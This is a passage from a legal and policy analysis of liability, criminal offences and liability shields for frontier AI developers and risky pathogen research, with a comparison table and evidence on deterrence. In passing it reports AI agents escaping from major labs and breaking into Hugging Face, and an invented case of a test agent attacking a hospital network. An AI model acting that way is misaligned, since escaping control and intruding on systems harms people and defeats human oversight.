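The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a bill that any US state could adopt, would declare frontier AI abnormally dangerous, ending the argument over whether it is. The bill comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It would make a developer strictly liable if its model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

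The bill covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, although a state could choose a different figure. If several such developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. The bill exempts cloud providers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that only use the model.

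A developer could still deny that its model caused the harm, but it could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful or that the model had acted autonomously. A developer that lets people download its model would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release, no matter who was running the model. Victims could sue for damages, and the state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit where critical infrastructure is involved.

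The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives two main reasons for removing the requirement to prove fault. Victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence, and developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller businesses that have little ability to test the model. The bill would void those contracts.

The bill's thresholds count deaths and injuries together over any twelve months, even if they are unrelated, which causes some odd results. If a court found that a chatbot with a billion users had caused 100 separate suicides in a year, the developer would be strictly liable for all of them, but if it had caused 99, each family would have to prove negligence or a defect. The first family to sue might not know for months which rule applied. The bill also lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, although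 harm to one person cannot meet the threshold of 100 deaths. A judge would probably read the phrase as covering anyone hurt in a catastrophe, but a state that adopts the bill should reword it. Because the bill does not require insurance, it also leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

The Future of Life Institute's companion bill for smaller accidents, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, so victims could sue over a defect.

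Anthony Aguirre, who leads the institute, proposed a tougher regime in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Anyone who trains or operates a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable would be strictly liable for any harm it does, with no minimum number of deaths. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems, or of systems they can guarantee are safe and controllable, would face only ordinary liability rules.

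Personal liability partly addresses the judgment-proof problem, because an executive who could lose a house or go to prison has something at stake even if the company is sure to go bankrupt. Executives are already liable in tort for wrongs they take part in, so personal civil liability adds little. The criminal penalties would add more, since American law has no general crime of managing a company with gross negligence.

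### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent their systems from doing serious harm. He models it on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which took effect in September 2025. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone senior knew about the fraud.

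Under Slabe's offence, a prosecutor would have to prove two things:

1. an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute
2. the defendant developed the system and deployed it, which includes using it internally.

The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Conviction would not require intent or knowledge on the part of anyone at the company or the AI system. Slabe also wants courts to be able to order a company to withdraw a model, or to put the company on probation while it builds a proper safety programme. He does not specify the threshold or the size of the fine.

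He thinks damages alone are inadequate because they move money between two parties and do not establish whether the conduct was wrong. But he also rejects a criminal offence with no defence, because convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express. Such an offence would also discourage useful work. Society loses little from strict liability for moving nuclear waste, he argues, because the activity has one narrow purpose, whereas AI has many.

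Slabe's offence differs from the British one in section 199, which applies only after a human being has committed fraud. An AI system could cause harm without anyone having done wrong, and the company would then be guilty under Slabe's offence only because it failed to prove that it had taken care. Slabe cites a related American crime, which a bank commits by wilfully failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, as TD Bank admitted doing in 2024. But the American prosecution must prove that the failure was wilful, and Slabe's offence would not require this.

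British experience suggests that the defence is hard to use. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, was the first company to put the similar defence in the Bribery Act 2010 to a jury. The jury convicted it in 2018, although it had some general policies on honest dealing and had reported the bribes to the police itself. An AI developer would have far more paperwork than Skansen, but it would be harder to judge whether its precautions were sufficient, because experts broadly agree on how to prevent bribery but not on how to contain an advanced agent. Slabe expects few convictions and says the purpose is to change how the industry behaves.

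*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online post written soon after the Hugging Face break-in, goes further than Slabe. It proposes treating whatever an AI does as the act of whoever deployed it. If a crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The proposal resembles Diamantis's. One reader objected that a dog's owner should pay the medical bills when the dog bites someone, but should not be treated as having bitten the victim on purpose. Another suggested banning a model that commits a crime, together with closely related models, until its developer has retrained it. A third replied that this would punish innocent businesses that had built products on the model. A court that ordered the withdrawal of a popular model under Slabe's offence would face the same problem.

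### Florida's plan to punish companies for chatbots' crimes

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed creating a different kind of corporate crime on 8 September 2026, while his office was investigating OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. It would apply when an AI system takes part in a crime. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, it would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes the system, and is aimed at companies with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment and safety settings.

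WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) lists the sanctions Uthmeier has in mind: heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and possibly a suspension of the company's business in Florida. He also said his office was looking into how much executives knew about chatbots' behaviour and how involved they were. He had not yet drafted the legislation, and The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that his office did not release the full wording.

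The missing details matter more here than in the other proposals. Uthmeier has not said what state of mind a company would need, or whether good safeguards would be a defence. If the law required no particular state of mind and allowed no such defence, a company could be guilty whenever a criminal got useful information from its chatbot. The word "distributes" could also cover an app store that had never seen the conversation. If the law instead required that someone at the company knew about the crime and wanted to help, it would add little to the aiding and abetting rule he is already trying to use.

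A narrower version could work, in which the legislature makes it a crime for a company to ignore a specific threat that its own staff or systems had flagged. Uthmeier seems to want something like this, since he complained that the gunman's questions should at least have led to a warning to the police.

### A ban on building superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September 2026, would punish developers before any harm is done. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, quotes Casar's complaint that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" and cites the agents that had escaped from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

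According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban building or deploying either. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. That threshold is a tenth of the Future of Life Institute's figure and probably about half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

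*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that an individual who broke the bill's rules could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases. A company would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The definitions are the bill's weakest part. Earlier in September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* described superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The bill's later wording is narrower, but doesn't specify which humans and tasks count. AI models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but still fail at some work that an ordinary office worker could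 do. Experts could easily disagree in good faith about whether a model meets the definition.

Casar also said the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes the last of these only as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because almost any current chatbot can deceive people, so a ban on systems with that ability would outlaw products that hundreds of millions of people use.

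The sponsors' summary doesn't mention the defendant's state of mind, but a court would probably require prosecutors to prove it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man charged with possessing an unregistered machine gun said he had thought it was an ordinary rifle. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun, partly because the crime carried up to ten years in prison. Under the same reasoning, they would have to prove that a developer knew its system had the forbidden abilities. That would be easy if the developer's own tests had found the abilities, but very hard if they had emerged without anyone looking for them.

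The pause is much easier to enforce, since a developer knows roughly how much computing power it is using. It would also apply to careful and careless companies alike. Some employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for confronting the danger but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thinks the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

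### Britain's offences for self-driving car companies

The UK has already created special crimes for companies whose AI endangers life. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a company to take responsibility for how a self-driving car behaves. A person in the driving seat cannot then be prosecuted for most driving offences committed while the car drives itself.

Under the Act, the company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds such information that it should have disclosed. The Act does not make the company guilty of careless driving. The offence is more serious if a death or serious injury follows, and responsible individuals can go to prison. A company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027,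 so no court has yet applied these offences.

This approach avoids arguments over how safe the software should have been. A prosecutor has to prove what the company knew or reported, and can usually do so with documents. But it needs a regulator entitled to ask for information. Frontier AI developers in the United States have no such regulator, although California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

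### Sanctions for pathogen research

The main American sanctions for gain-of-function research depend on who pays for it. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that told agencies to add conditions to life-science grants. A recipient that violates them can lose its current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also lets agencies treat a scientist's violation as the employer's, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff.

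The order has a second, less obvious sanction. Grant recipients must agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This is the language of the False Claims Act, a statute against defrauding the government that allows triple damages and lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. A laboratory that took a grant after knowingly or recklessly making a false certification could therefore owe three times what it received, without anyone having to prove that the research caused an infection.

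None of this applies to privately funded laboratories. Under the order, officials were to propose legislation for research without federal funding, but Congress does not appear to have passed any. Since 2023, Florida has prohibited any research in the state that is reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, whoever pays for it, and its health department can enforce the ban. A similar bill in Wisconsin, where one of the two H5N1 projects took place, did not become law.

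Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board that could block federal funding for high-risk life-science research. A Senate committee approved a version in 2024. Senator Roger Marshall has proposed a moratorium on federal funding for dangerous viral gain-of-function research. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both concern funding more than punishment. The July 2026 funding policy has made them less urgent for their supporters.

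Federal criminal law sets severe penalties for the unauthorized possession of a few named agents. Possessing certain listed pathogens without registering carries up to five years in prison. Since 2004, anyone who knowingly makes or possesses the smallpox virus without government authority has faced at least 25 years. The smallpox statute also covers any derivative that contains more than 85% of the virus's genetic sequence. Like the ban on superintelligence, it punishes people for building something whether or not anyone is hurt, but in this case a laboratory can measure whether it has exceeded the legal threshold.

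### Shields for developers that take safety measures

Some lawmakers and companies want less liability in return for precautions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability if its model causes at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must have come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before releasing the model. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

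The Illinois bill uses almost the same thresholds as the Future of Life Institute's proposal, but the institute would make a developer liable without fault once a hundred people die, whereas the bill would end the developer's liability for negligence. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). It does not appear to have become law.

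In 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed giving AI developers immunity from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish how the systems work and what they cannot do. That year, Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the White House, suggested letting developers opt in to oversight by licensed private regulators in exchange for protection from tort suits over their users' misconduct.

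Supporters of these shields argue that juries decide what reasonable care meant only after an accident, so a developer cannot know in advance whether its precautions will be enough and may hold back useful products. They add that a shield rewards developers for testing their models and publishing the results. Congress made a similar bargain over childhood vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had driven most manufacturers out of the market. It restricted suits against them but also set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without proof of fault.

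The Illinois bill has no such fund, so the families of a hundred people killed through ordinary carelessness could get nothing from the developer. Its conditions are also weak, because the developer writes its own safety protocol, need only summarise it, and can redact it to protect trade secrets. The bill sets no standard for the protocol's quality. A developer can skip both documents for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in risk from one it has already evaluated in much the same way. A shield that depended on passing an outside audit and paying into a compensation fund would be much easier to defend. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, has compared immunity and no-fault compensation as alternatives to ordinary tort suits for harm by AI agents, but the vaccine scheme shows that a legislature can combine them.

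### Could one class of liability cover both fields?

A legislature that wanted to cover virology and AI together could list the activities it considers ultra-hazardous or write a general test of risk. A general test is workable for compensation because courts already have one in the law of abnormally dangerous activities, and because the defendant risks losing money rather than liberty.

A general criminal offence is much riskier. If it were a crime to do research that creates a serious risk of mass death, scientists who make influenza more transmissible could not know whether they were breaking the law until a jury chose between Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the risk and Fouchier's.

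The US Constitution requires a criminal statute to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to limit arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a statute that gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate its risk and decide whether that was serious enough, and they kept reaching different answers. The Court said it was not questioning laws under which a jury decides whether someone's actual conduct created a substantial risk. A general offence could therefore survive if it concerned the risk of a particular experiment or test, but would be more likely to be struck down if judges had to rate the risk of a whole field of research.

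A list gives much better notice, but it goes out of date. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a dangerous model may soon need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, while many harmless ones may use more. A list of viruses likewise omits any that do not exist yet. Florida's ban and the July 2026 federal policy avoid this problem by describing outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, instead of naming pathogens. However, this approach requires scientists to predict an experiment's result, even though they may be running the experiment because they do not know it.

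The best way to cover both fields would probably be to use the same offence structure for both, with a separate list of activities for each. The legislature would name the activities that need a licence and let a specialist regulator for each field update the details. It would be a crime to do listed work without a licence or to break a licence's safety conditions, with a higher sentence if people died. British law already works roughly like this for genetically modified organisms. A laboratory needs the safety regulator's consent before it starts high-containment work, and breaking the rules is a crime. Researchers would at least know in advance what they may not do, but the scheme could fail if the regulator was slow, captured by the industry or unable to keep up with it.

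### The burden of proof and the size of the penalty

Slabe describes his offence as negligence "with the onus of persuasion reversed", and defends this on the ground that the company holds the evidence.

In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court let a state require a man accused of murder to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because the prosecution still had to prove every element of murder. A legislature could therefore make it a crime for a company's AI system to cause harm, and make the company's precautions a defence that the company must prove. A critic would answer that intentional killing is plainly wrong even before the defendant explains himself, but that training a model which later causes harm may not be.

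Courts in other countries look more closely at whether a reversed burden of proof is fair. In *R v Davies* (2002), England's Court of Appeal upheld a rule that makes an employer prove it took all reasonably practicable precautions, because the employer had chosen to run the business and knew the facts. The court also took into account that the offence then carried only a fine. Canada's Supreme Court accepted a similar burden by a narrow majority in *R v Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), a case about misleading advertising, even though individuals faced up to five years in prison. A reversed burden is thus easier to justify for a company that faces a fine than for an engineer who faces 20 years in prison.

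Courts also cannot undo the heaviest penalties. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm collapsed, eliminating tens of thousands of jobs. Three years later the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The corporate death penalty in the Sanders and Casar bill would destroy a company deliberately, for a crime whose definition is still disputed. A dissolved AI company would also leave behind its trained models, which someone would have to guard or destroy. For most violations, a fine linked to revenue and a court order to stop would punish the company without these risks.

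### The proposals applied to the two invented cases

None of the AI proposals would apply to the laboratory case. Even if the Future of Life Institute's bill covered pathogens, 40 deaths would not meet its threshold unless at least 500 people had also fallen seriously ill. Florida's ban would make the experiment unlawful there from the start, at any biosafety level. If the team had a federal grant, it could lose the money and become ineligible for more.

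An offence like Slabe's, adapted for laboratories, would change the case most. The prosecutor would have to show only that the laboratory's virus had caused or materially contributed to the deaths, not that better containment would have prevented the first infection. Sequencing would establish that. The team would then have to prove that its precautions were reasonable. Its own written assessment would be the main evidence against it, and a conviction would be very likely.

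In the test-network case, the three deaths are far below the institute's threshold, so the families would have to argue that the attack on the hospital had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill's definition of that term covers systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on public health or safety, and a single hospital might not qualify. Slabe's offence would apply if the legislature set a low enough threshold, because he counts internal use as deployment. The developer would then probably be convicted, for the same reason that it would lose a civil suit if the burden of proof were reversed.

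The Illinois shield would not protect the developer, because only three people died. Suppose instead that the agent had shut down hospitals across the state and killed 150 patients. The attack would be a crime if a person had done it, so the developer would have a good argument that the shield covered its negligence, if it had published the required documents. But the bill's conditions refer to what a developer does before and at a model's release, so a court would have to decide how they apply to a model still being tested.

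Most of these proposals would not cover the harmless variants, because they apply only when there is injury or damage. Uthmeier's proposal might cover the agent's break-in, but hacking requires intent, and he has not explained how a court could find that an AI had committed the crime. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the developer would probably have broken the pause just by working on an advanced agent, however well it had sealed the network. An offence like the one in the Automated Vehicles Act would apply only if the developer or the laboratory had misled a regulator about its precautions.

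| Proposal or law | Trigger | Fault required | Who is liable | Defence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Catastrophic harm by a frontier model | None | Frontier developers, jointly | No defence of due care | Damages and civil penalties |
| Aguirre's essay | Harm by highly autonomous, general and capable AI | None; gross negligence or wilful misconduct for executives | Developers, operators and executives | Ordinary fault rules for weak, narrow, passive or provably safe systems | Damages; criminal penalties in the worst cases |
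| Slabe's offence | Harm above a threshold | None for the prosecution to prove | Company that developed and deployed the system | Reasonable precautions and due diligence | Conviction, fine and court orders |
| Uthmeier's proposal | AI takes part in a crime | Not specified | Companies that own, control or distribute the AI | Not specified | Fines, payments to victims, monitoring, suspension |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Building superintelligence or breaking the pause | Not stated in the summary; probably knowledge | Any person or company | Federal approval, for advanced AI only | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution |
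| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | False or withheld safety information | None for the prosecution to prove against the company | Authorised companies and responsible individuals | Reasonable precautions and due diligence | Fines and prison |
| US executive order of May 2025 | Breach of grant conditions | None for loss of funding; knowledge or recklessness for false claims | Grant recipients and their institutions | Not specified | Loss of funding for up to five years; triple damages |
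| Florida's 2023 pathogen ban | Research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Not specified | Anyone doing the research in Florida | Not specified | Enforcement by the health department |
| Illinois shield bill | Critical harm by a frontier model | Intention or recklessness | Frontier developers | Published safety protocol and transparency report | No damages for negligence if the conditions are met |

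## Whether the threat of liability makes research safer

Proposals for stricter liability assume that people who expect to pay damages or go to prison for a disaster will try harder to prevent one. The assumption is reasonable, but hardly anyone has tested it on research that could start a pandemic. In *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?*, written for the US research organisation RAND, Anderson, Epstein and colleagues (2026) examined the safety incentives that tort law gives life scientists and their institutions. They described existing knowledge of what incentives liability creates, and whether those incentives change behaviour, as limited.

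The effect of the threat of liability on research safety would be hard to test directly because escapes are rare, laboratories seldom share their accident records, and no court appears to have made a laboratory pay for a human outbreak. Better evidence comes from fields where accidents are common enough to measure.

### Deterrence in workplaces and companies

Cotton-Barratt cited industrial safety as a field in which liability had improved behaviour, but gave no figures. The best support for this is workers' compensation, which makes American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Many employers pay higher insurance premiums after a year with more injuries. Around 1990 the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that deaths at work would have been at least a fifth higher without the scheme. But insurers can price this risk because injuries at work are frequent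 enough to give them a long record of claims, and they have no such record for pandemics.

The evidence on punishing companies is weaker. In 2014, Sally Simpson, a criminologist at the University of Maryland, and her colleagues reviewed 106 studies of corporate crime. They found little sign that new laws or punishments worked on their own. Companies broke the law less when governments combined several measures, such as inspections, penalties and advice. Many of the studies could not separate cause from effect, because regulators rarely choose at random whom to punish.

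California's workplace safety regulator inspected randomly chosen businesses in dangerous industries. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of them with 409 similar businesses that it had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Johnson later studied press releases that the federal regulator issued when a fine exceeded a set amount. After a release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. He estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction.

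It is much less clear that homicide laws prevent deaths at work. In Great Britain, such deaths fell from more than 220 in the year before the Corporate Manslaughter Act took effect to about 150 two years later. But by then a recession had stopped work on many building sites, and prosecutors had not yet convicted anyone under the Act. Comparison is easier in Australia, where states and territories adopted industrial manslaughter offences at different times. The Australian Capital Territory's took effect in 2004 and Queensland's in 2017, and most of the others followed from 2020. The national rate of deaths at work roughly halved between 2007 and 2017, when almost none of the country had such an offence, and has fallen more slowly since. The later laws may still have saved lives, since the easiest safety improvements had probably already been made, but these figures provide little evidence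 that they did.

The problem is worse in virology because laboratory accidents that cause pandemics are rare. At the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, a laboratory has a 0.01% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Even if its head were certain to get ten years in prison afterwards, the expected sentence would be about nine hours for each year of work. Criminologists broadly agree that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Annual inspections, with fines for faults such as a broken air seal, therefore probably do more for safety than long prison sentences that would rarely be served.

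### Deterrence in hospitals and university laboratories

Medical malpractice is the most studied kind of negligence. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, and her colleagues reviewed 37 American studies in 2020 and found that in most of them, a greater risk of being sued was not associated with better care. NIH's *Using Sovereign Immunity to Examine the Effects of Tort Liability* (2020), a summary of a research grant, also reports little evidence that caps on malpractice damages changed the quality of care.

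The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied US military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue over their treatment but their families could. The hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, and those patients did no worse on any outcome the economists measured. The threat of a suit seems to have led hospitals to do more tests and procedures without making patients healthier.

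Other researchers disagree. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 and found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose afterwards. The effect may be so hard to detect partly because most injured patients never sue. Only one in ten malpractice injuries leads to a lawsuit, according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994). Doctors also have insurance, and their premiums often depend more on their speciality than on their own record.

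The closest evidence comes from laboratories at the University of California after Sheri Sangji's death in the UCLA laboratory fire. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023) compared the university's "wet" laboratories, which handle chemicals and biological materials, with its "dry" ones, which do theory and computing. The wet laboratories had to adopt much stricter safety practices after the accident, but their publication rate did not fall noticeably relative to that of the dry ones. The wet laboratories that had used dangerous compounds most frequently began using fewer flammable substances and took up fewer hazardous compounds that were new to them.

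This is encouraging because it suggests that scientists can work more safely without producing much less. It does not show that prosecution made them work more safely, because within a few years of the criminal charges the death had also shocked people, state regulators had fined the university, and the university had imposed new rules. Galasso and colleagues also measured publications and the choice of chemicals, not injuries.

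Liability can also change institutions' behavior in less useful ways. *The Rise of Litigation in Human Subjects Research* (Mello, Studdert and Brennan, 2003) predicted that lawsuits over medical experiments would make the boards that review them more legalistic without protecting volunteers any better. A biosafety committee that feared a suit might likewise spend its time on paperwork. The effect of liability also seems to depend on its size. The National Academies' book cites a study in which low to moderate liability costs encouraged companies to do more research and development, perhaps to make their products safer, and only very high costs discouraged it.

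### Why liability may discourage people from looking for danger

Even if liability makes researchers more careful, it may discourage them from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of being sued discourages frontier AI developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover those risks, and he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". In the 1990s, legal scholars made a similar complaint about toxic chemicals. If a manufacturer never studied a chemical's long-term effects, injured people had little evidence that the chemical had made them ill.

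Suppose that a safety test costs $1 million and has a 1-in-10 chance of finding a flaw, which the developer can fix for $30 million. An unfixed flaw has a 1-in-10 chance of causing an accident that does $500 million of harm. The expected harm without the test is $5 million, while testing and fixing any flaw costs $4 million on average, so the developer ought to run the test. But if victims could seldom prove that the developer should have tested, and so won only one lawsuit in five, the developer would expect to pay $1 million in damages for not testing and would save $3 million on average by skipping the test.

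A strictly liable developer would expect to pay the full $5 million and would run the test. Strict liability therefore removes much of the reason to avoid testing, provided the developer can pay. It does less to encourage openness, because victims still have to prove what caused their injuries, and a developer can make that harder by keeping fewer logs.

Nearly all liability gives researchers some reason not to look for risks or record them, but criminal penalties for individuals give them the strongest reason. The awareness requirement for recklessness and the English ruling in *Rose* both favour defendants who never looked. An engineer who might go to prison because of a memo also has a stronger reason not to write it than one whose employer might pay damages.

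One reply is to penalise ignorance. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products, so a company that had not looked for a danger could not plead ignorance of it. Criminal law sets a stricter test. Its doctrine of wilful blindness applies only if the defendant believes that a fact is highly likely to be true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. An AI developer that cancels a test because the early results look alarming might meet that definition, but one that never planned the test would not.

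A legislature can solve that part of the problem more simply by requiring the test. Skipping the test would then be a breach in itself, so prosecutors would not have to show what it would have revealed. But such a rule covers only the dangers that legislators or regulators have thought of, and the developer's own staff may be the first to notice a new one.

Liability can also punish secrecy directly. Garber (2013), in *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation*, concluded that holding drug companies liable for withholding safety information discourages them from doing so. But he could not determine whether pharmaceutical liability as a whole does more good than harm.

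### Aviation and protected reporting

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

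The US government responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than two million reports.

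Nobody can say how many crashes the reporting system has prevented, since flying became safer over the same decades for many reasons. But it shows that a government can protect people who report mistakes without abolishing liability. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline is strictly liable for a passenger's death on an international flight up to roughly $200,000. It is also liable for losses above that amount unless it proves that neither it nor its staff was negligent, or that someone else was solely to blame.

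A similar system would protect only some of the people in the two invented cases. The engineer who misconfigured the AI developer's network made an honest mistake and could expect protection for reporting it before anything happened. The manager who knowingly started the test without a check and the virologists who deliberately chose the lower biosafety level could not. The system's designers would also have to decide whether an agent's break-in counts as an accident if no patient is hurt. California already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and exempts those reports from public-records requests, but it does not offer the developers immunity.

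*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 US AI specialists on 11 kinds of policy over three rounds of questions. The specialists rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the two most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory standards among the least promising, but they were not very optimistic about any of the 11. They answered in January and February 2025, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and might rank mandatory measures higher now.

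### Whether safety records protect the people who keep them

The fear that keeping records increases liability may be partly mistaken. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that developers who document their safety work thoroughly lower their exposure to lawsuits, because they can show a court that they took care. They draw on nuclear power, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity. Their most direct evidence is a study of nuclear security by Debra Decker and Kathryn Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and concluded that good governance records can significantly reduce an operator's liability and help it get insurance. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) also argue that a developer can lower its exposure by taking due care.

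Kierans and colleagues contrast this with Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where, according to research they cite, nuclear managers followed formal procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. They want developers to record how they weighed each risk and why they accepted it, and to have a plan for halting development if a model proves too dangerous. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests such a plan in its voluntary guidance. Many developers appear not to have one, and Kierans and colleagues think those companies are therefore already breaching their duty of care. That goes too far, because a court could treat the guidance as evidence of what care requires without finding every departure from it negligent.

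Their main claim is right about developers who act on what they write down, but it does not help the virologists in the laboratory case, who ignored their own assessment. Decker and Rauhut also reported what legal professionals expected, not how lawsuits turned out. In aviation, regulators require software makers to keep detailed records, so no company gains an advantage by keeping none. Under a voluntary scheme, companies are still tempted to keep none.

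Hospitals have tested openness more directly. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. New claims fell by about a third and lawsuits by about two-thirds. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but it clearly did not cause the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers had feared. Patients may sue partly because nobody will tell them what happened. It is harder to guess whether 40 bereaved families would respond the same way.

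### Hindsight and scapegoats

Jurors judge a decision already knowing its outcome, and hindsight can bias them. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against a flood. About a quarter of those who judged the decision in advance thought the precaution necessary. Among those told that the city had not taken it and a flood had followed, more than half called the city negligent. Warning people about the bias made almost no difference. After a pandemic, jurors might find it very hard to believe that a careful scientist could have put the chance of one at 1 in 10,000.

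Real malpractice claims are somewhat reassuring, because insurers and courts usually did not pay for a bad outcome alone. In a 2006 study, David Studdert and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims. Patients had received money in 73% of the claims where the reviewers found an injury caused by medical error, and in 28% of those where they found an injury but no error. But the reviewers also knew how each patient had fared, so they may have shared some of the jurors' bias.

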